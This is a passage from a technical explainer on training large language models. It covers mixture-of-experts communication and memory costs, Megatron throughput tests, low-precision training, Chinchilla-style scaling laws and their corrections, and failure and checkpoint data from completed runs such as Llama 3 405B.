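DeepSeek-V3, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is 7,168 wide and uses 8 of 256 experts per layer for each token. With 4,096 tokens per GPU and 64 GPUs, the formula gives about 460 MB at 16 bits, which would take 9 milliseconds at 50 GB/s. Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports 9.2 milliseconds for a standard exchange among 64 H100s, in a test with the same width, text length and number of experts. The exchange took 0.9 milliseconds on 64 GB200s, which Nvidia sells in racks with fast links among 72 GPUs. DeepSeek-V3 has 58 MoE layers, so one forward pass needs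 116 such exchanges and the backward pass needs another 116.

The copies of tokens sent to the experts also take up memory. *Memory-Efficient Expert Routing for Distributed MoE Training* (Tarafder, Kestor and colleagues, 2026) recorded the memory use of a small four-block model on eight H100s. Memory use rose from about 14 GB to as much as 51 GB whenever an MoE layer ran, because each token became eight copies and each GPU held several sets of copies at once. The paper's alternative passes either the experts' parameters or the tokens around a ring of GPUs and processes one portion at a time. This reduced the peak by about 15 GB.

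For long texts, developers often add context parallelism, which gives each GPU one stretch of the text. The GPUs need to communicate only for attention, where tokens in one stretch need information from the others. Context parallelism also lets several GPUs share a single text when the batch would otherwise become too large.

### The early Megatron-LM tests

*Megatron-LM* (Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues at Nvidia, 2019) introduced this form of tensor parallelism. It trained a language model with 8.3 billion parameters on 512 V100 GPUs, with eight GPUs sharing each copy of the model. The cluster sustained 15.1 petaFLOP/s. On average, each GPU ran at 76% of the speed of a single GPU training a smaller model alone.

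*Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) combined tensor parallelism inside servers with pipelines between them. This avoided the slow exchanges that had limited the baseline in the first ZeRO tests. On 3,072 A100s, the software ran training steps for a trillion-parameter model at 502 petaFLOP/s, or 163 teraFLOP/s per GPU, which was 52% of the peak. These figures include the forward pass repeated for activation checkpointing, so MFU, which excludes it, was closer to 39%.

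Narayanan and colleagues timed these steps but did not train the model. They estimated that training it on 450 billion tokens would take 84 days. Training it on 20 tokens per parameter would have taken about ten years on the same cluster.

### The 2026 tests of MoE training

Megatron Core is the current version of this software. In March 2026, Nvidia published tests of it with DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, an MoE model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Nvidia counts 685 billion total parameters in DeepSeek-V3, of which 37 billion are active. The texts were 4,096 tokens long in every row except the last.

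| Model | GPUs | Number format | TFLOP/s per GPU | Tokens per second per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 256 GB300 | 8-bit | 1,233 | 4,730 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 256 GB200 | 8-bit | 1,048 | 4,020 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 256 GB200 | 16-bit | 857 | 3,298 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1,024 H100 | 8-bit | 368 | 1,412 |
| Qwen3-235B | 256 GB300 | 8-bit | 974 | 6,583 |
| Qwen3-235B | 256 GB200 | 8-bit | 919 | 6,212 |
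| Qwen3-235B | 256 GB200 | 16-bit | 750 | 5,100 |
| Qwen3-235B | 256 H100 | 16-bit | 320 | 2,132 |
| Qwen3-235B, texts of 131,072 tokens | 128 GB300 | 8-bit | 1,150 | 1,556 |

An H100 has a 16-bit peak of about 990 TFLOP/s, so the Qwen run on H100s reached roughly 32% of it. The DeepSeek run on H100s reached about 19% of the 8-bit peak, which is twice as high.

Nvidia describes three obstacles, which it calls the memory, communication and compute efficiency walls. All three arise because an MoE model has many parameters but does little arithmetic per token. In a dense model, more parameters also mean more arithmetic, which the GPUs can do while data travels between them.

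Without memory optimizations, training DeepSeek-V3 on 256 GPUs with 16-bit numbers would take 199.5 GB per GPU, and an H100 has 80 GB. Activations account for 131 GB of the total. One optimization saves 26.3 GB without adding arithmetic. Normally, a GPU multiplies each expert's output by the router's score and stores that output for the backward pass. But the expert's last operation is a plain matrix multiplication, so multiplying its input by the score gives the same result, and the GPU no longer needs to store the output. Recomputing only a few operations that take little compute saves another 42.4 GB and adds less than 5% to the arithmetic, far less than recomputing whole layers would.

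Saving memory can also make training faster. For Qwen3-235B, moving some activations to CPU memory let the engineers spread the experts over 64 GPUs instead of 16 and stop splitting matrices between pairs of GPUs. Throughput rose by 15%, and memory use stayed almost the same.

Before optimization, communication between experts takes about 20% of DeepSeek-V3's training time when it stays inside a GB200 rack, and 40–60% when it crosses between H100 servers. Faster exchange software reduces the share on H100s to 30–40%. The system then runs the forward pass of one micro-batch alongside the backward pass of another, so one can compute while the other communicates. With this overlap, the GPUs spend less than 5% of the step only waiting for expert data. However, the overlapping exchanges occupy part of each GPU and make its matrix multiplications about 20% less efficient.

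The efficiency problem comes from having many small operations. Matrix multiplication takes about 70% of the time in Llama 3 405B, a dense model, but less than 50% in DeepSeek-V3. Sorting and moving tokens takes about 9% even after optimization, and the CPU sometimes cannot issue instructions fast enough to keep the GPU busy. Nvidia's software therefore combines small operations into larger ones and records sequences of instructions that the GPU can replay without the CPU. Replay works best when every array has a fixed size, but in an MoE model the number of tokens per expert changes from step to step.

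Attention and experts also need different layouts. Several GPUs can usefully share attention's large matrices, but splitting an expert's small matrices is inefficient. Older software used the same layout for both and spread experts only across copies of the model. In one Nvidia example with 256 GPUs, this limits expert parallelism to groups of 8 GPUs. Choosing the layouts separately allows groups of 64.

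All the throughput figures in the table assume an artificially even distribution of tokens over experts. In real training, some experts receive more tokens than others, and the GPUs that hold the less-used experts have to wait.

### How much the layout matters

Sarkar and colleagues at Amazon built a program that predicts the utilization of an MoE model for any layout. They measured how long B200s take for basic operations, such as matrix multiplications of various sizes and exchanges among various numbers of GPUs. The program adds up these times and the pipeline's idle time. It applies one fitted correction for delays between servers and overlapping work within servers. The team compared the program's predictions with training runs at three model sizes.

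| Active parameters | Total parameters | GPUs | Average prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion | 16 billion | 32 | 9.6% |
| 5.4 billion | 127 billion | 256 and 512 | 9.0% |
| 18 billion | 434 billion | 512 | 13.2% |

The errors are relative, so a 13.2% error at a true utilization of 10% is 1.3 percentage points. For the two larger models, the five layouts with the highest predicted utilization were also the five best in practice. For the smallest model, four of the five predicted layouts were among the five best.

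Layout changed utilization by a factor of up to 3.1 for the largest model and 2.1 for the smallest. Almost all of this difference followed the pipeline fill ratio, the number of micro-batches divided by the number of stages. With 16 stages, utilization rose as the ratio increased from 0.25 to 1 and levelled off at about 10–12% from a ratio of 4. The formula for idle time explains most of this pattern. A 16-stage pipeline is busy for 21% of the step with 4 micro-batches, 52% with 16, and 81% with 64, and adding more beyond that helps little.

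Expert parallelism helped on up to eight GPUs, the number in one server. Spreading the 5.4-billion-parameter model's experts over 16 GPUs lowered utilization on both cluster sizes. Sarkar and colleagues therefore advise developers to avoid tensor parallelism on such servers if memory allows, spread the experts over exactly one server, and add pipeline stages only while the fill ratio stays at 4 or more.

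They also used the program to choose the model itself. They fitted a formula for the loss of an MoE model to the results of about 150 smaller training runs. A model is sparser when each token uses a smaller share of its parameters. Throughout the range they tested, the formula gives sparser models a lower loss for the same amount of training compute. But sparser models run less efficiently. On 512 GPUs, the sparsest model in one comparison would take 1.7 times as long per FLOP as the least sparse.

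A developer with a fixed cluster and deadline must therefore balance the two effects. For 256 GPUs and 20 days, the program selected a model with 14.5 billion active parameters out of about 330 billion, at a predicted utilization of 12.4%. The cluster would perform 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP with this model and could perform 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP with a denser one, but the denser model's loss would be higher. This result depends on extrapolating the loss formula to about 150 times the compute of the largest run used to fit it.

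The direct evidence for the choice of model comes from four training runs on 64 GPUs. The program correctly ranked their utilization. For much of the training, a model with 5.6 billion active parameters had a lower loss per FLOP than one with 8.5 billion. The larger model took the lead much earlier when Sarkar and colleagues counted GPU time. By the end, the difference per FLOP was within the noise of the curves. The study gives good evidence that layouts are predictable on this hardware, but only early evidence about which model to choose.

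The penalty for sparsity also depends on the software. Sarkar and colleagues used Megatron Core without many of its newer optimizations. Nvidia's 16-bit test of DeepSeek-V3, a model about as sparse as those Sarkar and colleagues tested, reached roughly a third of the GPU's peak, but Nvidia's racks also had fast links among many more GPUs. With better software or faster links, the best model for a given cluster could be sparser than this study suggests.

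### Training with 8-bit and 4-bit numbers

Recent GPUs can multiply 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, and the newest can multiply 4-bit numbers faster still. But numbers with fewer bits are less precise. The 4-bit format in Nvidia's software can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives.

The GPU therefore divides a matrix into small blocks and stores a scale factor for each. If the largest number in a block is 0.012, dividing by a scale of 0.002 turns it into 6. Another number in the block, 0.0051, becomes 2.55 and rounds to 3, so the GPU calculates with 0.006. But if the block also contained 0.6, the scale would have to be 0.1, and 0.0051 would round to zero. Small blocks limit how many numbers a single large one can affect in this way. MXFP8, Nvidia's standard 8-bit format for its newest chips, uses blocks of 32 numbers. Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4,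 uses blocks of 16 and a second scale for the whole matrix.

Training with NVFP4 needs further precautions. Before some multiplications, the software mixes numbers so that one very large value does not dominate its block. It also rounds gradients at random, so that 2.55 has a 55% chance of becoming 3 and a 45% chance of becoming 2. Rounding errors then tend to cancel out instead of pushing the parameters in one direction.

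Only the large matrix multiplications use the short number formats. The optimizer still needs a 32-bit copy of the parameters, and the embeddings and output layer normally stay at higher precision. The model states therefore shrink by a much smaller fraction than the number of bits in the formats. For DeepSeek-V3, 8-bit training cuts about 16 GB from the 131 GB of activations per GPU.

The speedup is also smaller than the peak rates suggest, because other parts of the step do not get faster and converting numbers takes time. In Nvidia's tests on GB200s, 8-bit training of DeepSeek-V3 was 22% faster than 16-bit training. Nvidia tuned each run separately, and the 16-bit run had twice as many pipeline stages and half the batch size, so the number format may not explain the whole difference.

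*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (Nvidia, 2025) reports a better-controlled comparison of loss. Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, once with 8-bit numbers and once mainly with 4-bit numbers, keeping some sensitive layers at 16 bits in the 4-bit run. The 4-bit model's loss was less than 1% higher for most of training and slightly more than 1.5% higher at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the 8-bit model 62.62%.

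Nvidia reports that its newest GPUs multiply 4-bit matrices two to three times as fast as 8-bit ones. That figure covers only the multiplications, so the comparison is better evidence of the loss in quality than of the time saved over a whole run. Even a small increase in loss can take much more training to make up. In a separate test with an 8-billion-parameter model, MXFP4, another 4-bit format, needed 36% more tokens to reach the same loss as NVFP4.

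### From timed steps to a full run

Throughput also depends on the software version. Nvidia reports its 2026 figures for version 0.16 of Megatron Core and expects later versions to be faster.

A short test also leaves out the failures and restarts of a full run, such as those in Beam's training. Sarkar and colleagues include a factor for such lost time in their formula for useful compute, but set it to 1, meaning no loss. Their program also omits delays in preparing text on the CPU, which they list as one reason real runs can be slower than predicted.

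Throughput is also almost useless for judging the quality of the model. With token routing fixed in advance, as in Nvidia's tests, the GPUs would run about as fast on random text as on real text, even though the model could learn nothing useful from it.

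## Scaling experiments: how much compute a larger model needs

The formula $C \approx 6ND$ gives the compute needed to train a model of a given size on a given number of tokens, but not how many tokens a larger model should be trained on. To find out, researchers train many small models, measure the loss of each, and fit a formula, called a scaling law, to the results. They then use the scaling law to predict the loss of models that are too expensive to train as a test.

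### The loss formula

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. A model that always assigned the correct token a probability of one in seven would have a loss of $\ln 7$, or about 1.95.

As Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, explains, loss falls along a power law as models, data and compute grow, which looks like a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The most common formula has three terms:

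$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

- $E$ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. Several different words can often follow the same text, so no model can predict every token.
- $A/N^{\alpha}$, the size term, is the extra loss that comes from having only $N$ parameters.
- $B/D^{\beta}$, the data term, is the extra loss that comes from training on only $D$ tokens.

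The constants $E$, $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from the fit. If $\alpha$ is 0.35, for example, doubling the parameters reduces the size term by 21%.

A fixed compute budget gives the lowest loss when 1% more parameters would help exactly as much as 1% more tokens, which means that $\alpha A/N^{\alpha} = \beta B/D^{\beta}$. Combining this condition with $C = 6ND$ gives

$$N_{\text{opt}} \propto C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}, \qquad D_{\text{opt}} \propto C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

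If the two exponents are equal, model size and data should both grow with the square root of compute. With 100 times as much compute, the model would be ten times larger and trained on ten times as many tokens.

### Kaplan and Chinchilla

Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and concluded in 2020 that most extra compute should go into making models larger. In their fit, the best model size grew as $C^{0.73}$, where $C$ is compute, so with ten times more compute the best model was 5.4 times as large but trained on only 1.9 times as much data. Over the next two years, developers trained very large models on relatively little text. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

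Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind reached a different answer in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and analysed them in three ways. In one, they fixed a compute budget and trained models of several sizes on it, giving the smaller ones more tokens. They then plotted loss against size. The curve was U-shaped because the smallest models had too few parameters and the largest were trained on too little text. They repeated this for nine budgets to track how the model size with the lowest loss changed. In all three analyses, the best model size and amount of training data grew at roughly equal rates as compute increased, with size proportional to compute raised to a power between 0.46 and 0.50.

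DeepMind then tested the prediction on a much larger scale. Its model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and had trained on 300 billion tokens. DeepMind used about the same compute to train a new model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored about 67.5% and Gopher 60%. Chinchilla did better in 51 of the subjects and worse in four. It also needs a quarter as much compute to run as Gopher.

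The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because Chinchilla also used a different version of the Adam optimizer, a slightly different tokenizer, a modified mix of text and a 32-bit copy of its parameters in the optimizer. These changes may explain a little of its lead, but results from the small models had supported the same conclusion.

### Why the studies disagreed, and a correction

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the schedule for the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers normally lower the learning rate gradually, and a model reaches its best loss only near the end of the schedule. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for all their models and measured losses partway through. This made short training runs look worse than they would have with a shorter schedule, which distorted the comparison between model size and amount of data.

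Later experiments found other causes. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced Kaplan's result, then removed the difference by counting the compute of the model's output layer, shortening the warm-up at the start of training, and tuning the optimizer separately for each model size. Carefully lowering the learning rate was not essential.

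*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* traces much of the gap to the embedding tables, which Kaplan and colleagues left out of their parameter counts. These tables are a large share of a small model. A model with 8 blocks, a width of 512 and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 25 million parameters in its blocks and about as many in its table. In a model with 64 blocks and a width of 8,192, the table is less than 1% of the total. So as small models grow, the count without embeddings rises faster than the full count, and the exponent comes out too high.

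Chinchilla's fit also needed correcting. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI recovered the data points from a figure in DeepMind's paper and refitted the formula. DeepMind's fitting software had stopped before it found the best values. The published uncertainty ranges were also implausibly narrow and would have required more than 600,000 training runs.

| | $E$ | $A$ | $B$ | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Best model for 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
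|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's published fit | 1.69 | 406 | 411 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.36 trillion parameters, 156 tokens each |
| Epoch AI's fit | 1.82 | 482 | 2,085 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 1.1 trillion parameters, 16 tokens each |

The two fits are similar at compute budgets near those of the experiments, but extrapolating to a frontier budget turns small differences in their exponents into a threefold difference in model size. Epoch AI's fit agrees better with DeepMind's other two methods and with the 20 tokens per parameter used to train Chinchilla.

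The new constants also show that too much of Gopher's compute went into making the model larger, which reduced a loss term that was already small. Gopher's size term is 0.05 and its data term is 0.13, for a predicted loss of 2.00. Chinchilla's two terms are both about 0.08, for a predicted loss of 1.97.

The best ratio of tokens to parameters depends on the text, the architecture and the training method, so it is not always 20. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta estimated from its own experiments that it should train a model with 402 billion parameters on 16.55 trillion tokens, or about 41 tokens per parameter.

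### A trillion parameters, dense and sparse

At 20 tokens per parameter, a dense model with a trillion parameters needs 20 trillion tokens, and therefore

$$6 \times 10^{12} \times 2 \times 10^{13} = 1.2 \times 10^{26} \text{ FLOP}$$

With ZeRO, 1,024 V100s could hold this model. If each delivers 38 TFLOP/s, as in the first ZeRO tests, the cluster performs 3.9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s and would need about 98 years to train the model. ZeRO's developers estimated 140 days, but they assumed the same training data as for a far smaller model. Finishing in 90 days would take about 400,000 V100s, or 39,000 newer chips that each deliver 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP/s.

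The table compares it with an MoE model of the same total size that has 35 billion active parameters and is trained on 50% more tokens.

| | Dense model | MoE model |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1 trillion | 1 trillion |
| Active parameters | 1 trillion | 35 billion |
| Training tokens | 20 trillion | 30 trillion |
| Model states | 16 TB | 16 TB |
| Training compute | 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
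| Time on 1,024 V100s at 38 TFLOP/s | 98 years | 5 years |

The MoE model needs 19 times less compute than a dense model with the same trillion parameters, though communication between experts would make the saving in training time smaller. The two models may not perform equally well despite having the same number of parameters, and the Chinchilla formula cannot compare them because it has only one number for model size.

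### How loss depends on total and active parameters

Several groups have extended the formula to MoE models. In *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025) fitted a version to more than 280 training runs with up to 5 billion total parameters. In their version, the constants and exponents of the size and data terms depend on the number of experts. Their rule of thumb for a fixed amount of memory is that an MoE model with up to eight experts will beat a dense model with the same total parameters if it trains on *n* times as many tokens, where *n* is its number of experts. For example, an eight-expert model with 8 billion total parameters trained on 1.28 trillion tokens would beat a dense model of the same size trained on 160 billion. Training the two would take about the same compute, because the MoE model uses roughly an eighth of its parameters per token.

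In *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), Tian, Chen and colleagues at Ant Group measured the advantage as the compute a dense model needs divided by the compute an MoE model needs to reach the same loss. In over 300 runs, this ratio grew as the share of active parameters fell and as total compute grew. To check this relationship, they trained an MoE model with 0.85 billion active parameters. It matched a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same trillion tokens, and used about a seventh of the compute.

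Adding experts to a model yields diminishing returns. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2, kept the number of experts used per token fixed and increased the total number available. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that, compared with a model that has 48 times as many experts as it uses per token, a model with 8 times as many needs 1.69 times the compute to reach the same loss, and one with 32 times as many needs 1.15 times the compute.

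The 2026 formula from Sarkar and colleagues also favours sparser models, but these models' lower hardware utilization cancels part of the gain. For example, Marin, an open project that trains language models in public, built an MoE model with 129 billion total and 16 billion active parameters. Hall (2026) reports in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that this model was 6.7 times more efficient than the project's dense models in theory, but only 3.6 times more efficient on Google's TPU v4 chips.

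These results suggest that the trillion-parameter MoE model in the example would have a higher loss than the dense one. To match it, the MoE model would need a 19-fold compute advantage, well above the seven-fold saving that Tian and colleagues confirmed. Their law predicts larger savings at larger scale, but the model they tested was far smaller than the trillion-parameter one.

Models with equal loss may not be equally capable either. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues at Apple, 2025) compared dense and sparse models with the same loss. They did about equally well on most tasks, but the denser models were better at reading comprehension, possibly because it depends more on the computation a model does per token than on the knowledge it can store.

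### Smaller models, trained for longer

The compute-optimal calculation leaves out the compute needed to serve the finished model, which is about 2 FLOP per active parameter for every token the model reads or writes. A developer with many users can save money by training a smaller model on more data than is compute-optimal.

Under Epoch AI's version of the formula, a model half the size of Chinchilla can reach the same loss if it is trained on more data. With 35 billion parameters, the size term rises from 0.08 to 0.10, so the data term has to fall from 0.075 to 0.053. That takes 3.6 trillion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion, which raises training compute by 30%. But serving each token takes half as much compute, a saving of 7 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. After about 2.5 trillion served tokens, the smaller model has used less compute overall.

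By this formula, a model with fewer than about 11 billion parameters could not match Chinchilla's loss however much text it was trained on, because its size term alone would be larger than Chinchilla's size and data terms combined.

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added serving costs to the scaling law and recommended smaller models for developers who expect around a billion requests. They also trained 47 models, some on as many as 10,000 tokens per parameter, and loss was still falling at the highest ratios. But formulas fitted only at ordinary ratios overestimated how much the extra tokens would help, so the 3.6 trillion tokens in the example may be too few.

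Parameter count only partly determines the cost of serving a model, since models of equal size can run at different speeds. *Making LLMs faster without sacrificing accuracy* (2026) describes a scaling law that accounts for design choices that affect speed.

Developers now train models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Beam was trained on about 1,000 tokens per active parameter. Marin's Snowball, which has 67 billion total and 2 billion active parameters, was trained on 10 trillion tokens, or 5,000 per active parameter. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) reports that Snowball outperformed the project's older 32-billion-parameter dense model on the tests that accompanied that model's release, with a tenth of the training compute. Snowball also had newer data and methods, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to its long training.

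### Marin's public prediction

Most developers publish scaling laws only after training, if at all, and outsiders cannot tell how many failed predictions they left out. Marin announces its predictions before a run and publishes the results as the run proceeds. In August 2026 it began training its largest model, with 535 billion total and 23 billion active parameters, on 18 trillion tokens. The first formula puts the compute at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), a Chinese press report, says the published plan, which had slightly more tokens, gave 2.7 × 10²⁴.

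Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) reports that the team first trained four small models of increasing size. The smallest had 1.6 billion total parameters and 61 million active ones, and the largest had 27.7 billion total and 1.2 billion active. Together they used about 1% of the compute planned for the main run. The team used runs 300 times smaller than the final one to predict the finished model's score on Paloma, a benchmark that measures how well a model predicts text from many sources. The announcement describes this prediction as a lower bound on performance, because the team intended to keep improving the model during the run. Pre-training, the main phase of learning from text, was due to finish on 1 December.

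The small models also helped the team find faults. In some, the gradients grew steadily during long training, and tests showed that a large run could have failed completely. The team fixed this by adding a small penalty on very large output scores. The ladder helped set the learning rate as well. Marin's fitted formula lowers it by about a fifth each time the number of training tokens doubles.

Some problems depend on the cluster and are harder to predict from small models. To keep GPUs from running out of memory, Marin's software limits how many tokens an expert can accept, and tokens above the limit skip that expert. In earlier experiments, the share of skipped tokens rose from about 7% to about 40% when the team lengthened the texts from 4,000 to 65,000 tokens, because many tokens in a long text tend to go to the same few experts. Marin therefore began the main run with short texts, where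 a new method kept the share near 3%, and lengthened them later.

The model's size depended on the team's hardware and deadline as well as the scaling law. The team had 768 GB200 GPUs and wanted the best model it could have by December. In *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (2026), Dial, who led the design, describes utilization in practice as the most important factor, ahead of how efficiently an architecture learns. Every week the team asked whether it would gain more from another week of tuning the software than it would lose in training time.

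Pre-training finished on 5 November, almost four weeks early. Hall had written in early September that the run was following its predictions, but it had been going for only about two weeks. The finished model's Paloma score will show whether the forecast was right. A score better than predicted would be weaker evidence for the scaling law than a close match, because the team changed the data mix and the software during the run and had promised only a lower bound.

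Marin's record before this run was good. Its law for dense models predicted the loss of models 300 times larger to within 0.2%, according to Hall, and Dial reports that two earlier MoE runs, of about 10²³ FLOP each, came within 1% of their targets. But even a 1% error in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute, because most of the loss is the fixed term $E$, which no amount of training removes. In Epoch AI's version of the Chinchilla formula, reducing the loss by 1% at this scale takes about 75% more compute, and reducing it by 0.2% takes about 11% more.

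### From loss to useful abilities

A scaling law holds for one combination of architecture, data and training method, and a better method can shift the whole curve. OpenAI recently published the losses of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on a private sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated for the evaluation organisation METR that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. OpenAI attributes the faster decline mostly to long-term research and investment in compute. The data relate loss to release date, not compute, so they cannot separate the effect of larger runs from that of better methods.

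The harder problem is that loss doesn't show what a model can do. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* lists some abilities that appeared as its models' losses fell. GPT-3.5, at a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason usefully in written steps. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. These losses are much lower than Chinchilla's because they were measured on code, which is more predictable than ordinary text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wrote the post, says it was not clear in advance that these abilities would appear at those losses. He expects other important abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

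A model's abilities can also improve while its loss hardly changes. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses though they are almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training, the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and reason through problems. OpenAI agrees that step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering this loss.

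Comparing losses between developers is difficult too. A model's loss per token depends on how its tokenizer divides text and which text the developer tests it on. Microsoft could compare its MAI-2 model directly with OpenAI's models, at a loss of 0.819, only because it used the same tokenizer and OpenAI let it use the private test data.

No one knows how much room for improvement remains, either. The two fits to DeepMind's experiments put $E$, the floor on loss, at 1.69 and 1.82. That difference of 0.13 is almost as large as the gap of 0.16 between the higher floor and Chinchilla's predicted loss.

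## What developers report from completed training runs

Benchmarks usually time a few training steps under good conditions. Developers who train a large model in full have to deal with broken chips, slow networks and uneven expert loads for weeks at a time. Some publish enough about their runs for a comparison.

| | Llama 3 405B | DeepSeek-V3 | MAI-Base-1 | MAI-Base-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer and year | Meta, 2024 | DeepSeek, 2024 | Microsoft, 2026 | Microsoft, 2026 |
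| Total parameters | 405 billion | 671 billion | 962 billion | 2.8 trillion |
| Active parameters | 405 billion | 37 billion | 34.7 billion | 80 billion |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion | 30 trillion | 50 trillion |
| Chips | 16,384 H100 | 2,048 H800 | 8,192 GB200 | 16,000 GB200 |
| Duration | 78 days | 54 days | 21 days | 38 days |
| Training compute ($6ND$) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 6.2 × 10²⁴ | 2.4 × 10²⁵ |
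| Average FLOP/s per chip | 3.4 × 10¹⁴ | 3.4 × 10¹⁴ | 4.2 × 10¹⁴ | 4.6 × 10¹⁴ |
| Share of 16-bit peak | 35% | 35% | 17% | 18% |

The average rate is the compute divided by the number of chips and the whole duration of the run, so failures and pauses lower it. It is therefore lower than the reported MFU implies, because developers usually measure MFU only while the chips are running training steps. The durations of the Llama and DeepSeek runs follow from published totals of GPU-hours, and that of MAI-Base-1 from its reported overhead.

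### Llama 3 405B

Meta trained Llama 3 405B, a dense model, mainly with 16-bit numbers. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, eight GPUs in a server shared each layer, 16 such groups formed a pipeline, and 128 pipelines worked on different parts of the batch, using all 16,384 GPUs. FSDP sharded the optimizer values and gradients across the pipelines.

Meta reported utilization of 43% on 8,192 GPUs and 41% on 16,384. It kept the batch the same size when it doubled the number of GPUs, so each pipeline had fewer texts to work on and spent more time idle. In a later phase with texts of 131,072 tokens, utilization was 38%.

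Meta also published a record of failures over 54 days of the run. The job stopped 466 times: 47 stops were planned, for firmware updates or configuration changes, and 419 were unexpected. Meta attributes about 78% of the unexpected stops to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Faulty GPUs caused 148 and GPU memory faults another 72. The cluster still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, and engineers had to do major manual work only three times.

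Some problems slowed the run without stopping it. Training speed varied by 1–2% over the day because the GPUs lowered their clock rates in the midday heat. One slow GPU could also delay thousands of others, so Meta built tools to identify slow GPUs from the timing of their communication with other GPUs. When all the GPUs paused at once, for instance to wait for a checkpoint, the data centre's power use could change by tens of megawatts.

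### Failures and the number of chips

A training step ends only when every GPU has delivered its share of the gradients, so a single failed GPU normally stops the whole job. If GPUs fail independently and at the same rate, a cluster with twice as many GPUs fails twice as often. Meta's 419 failures in 54 days come to one every 3.1 hours. Across 16,384 GPUs, that is one failure per 51,000 GPU-hours, or almost six years of work by a single GPU. At the same rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would fail about every half hour. This extrapolation is rough because software bugs and network faults may not grow in exact proportion to the number of GPUs.

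The main protection is the checkpoint, a saved copy of the parameters, the optimizer values and the position in the training data. After a failure, the cluster loads the last checkpoint and repeats the steps since then. Suppose that saving a checkpoint pauses training for a time $\delta$, that the cluster saves one every $\tau$, that failures come every $M$ on average, and that a restart takes $R$. Then

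$$\text{lost share of time} \approx \frac{\delta}{\tau} + \frac{\tau}{2M} + \frac{R}{M}$$

The middle term is the repeated work, which averages half a checkpoint interval per failure. Saving more often reduces repeated work but adds pauses. The best interval is $\tau = \sqrt{2\delta M}$, a rule John Young published in 1974. The table applies this rule to Meta's failure rate, with illustrative values for the pause and the restart.

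| GPUs | Time between failures | Pause per checkpoint | Restart | Best interval | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 10 seconds | 10 minutes | 8 minutes | 10% |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 10 seconds | 10 minutes | 3 minutes | 43% |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 1 second | 2 minutes | 1 minute | 10% |

Larger clusters therefore need faster checkpoints and, above all, faster restarts. On 100,000 GPUs with ten-minute restarts, restarting accounts for about three quarters of the lost time.

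### DeepSeek-V3 and its slow links

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 GPUs. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China under American export rules. It multiplies matrices at the same peak rate as the H100, but the links between GPUs in a server are less than half as fast. Expert parallelism depends heavily on these links and on the even slower network between servers.

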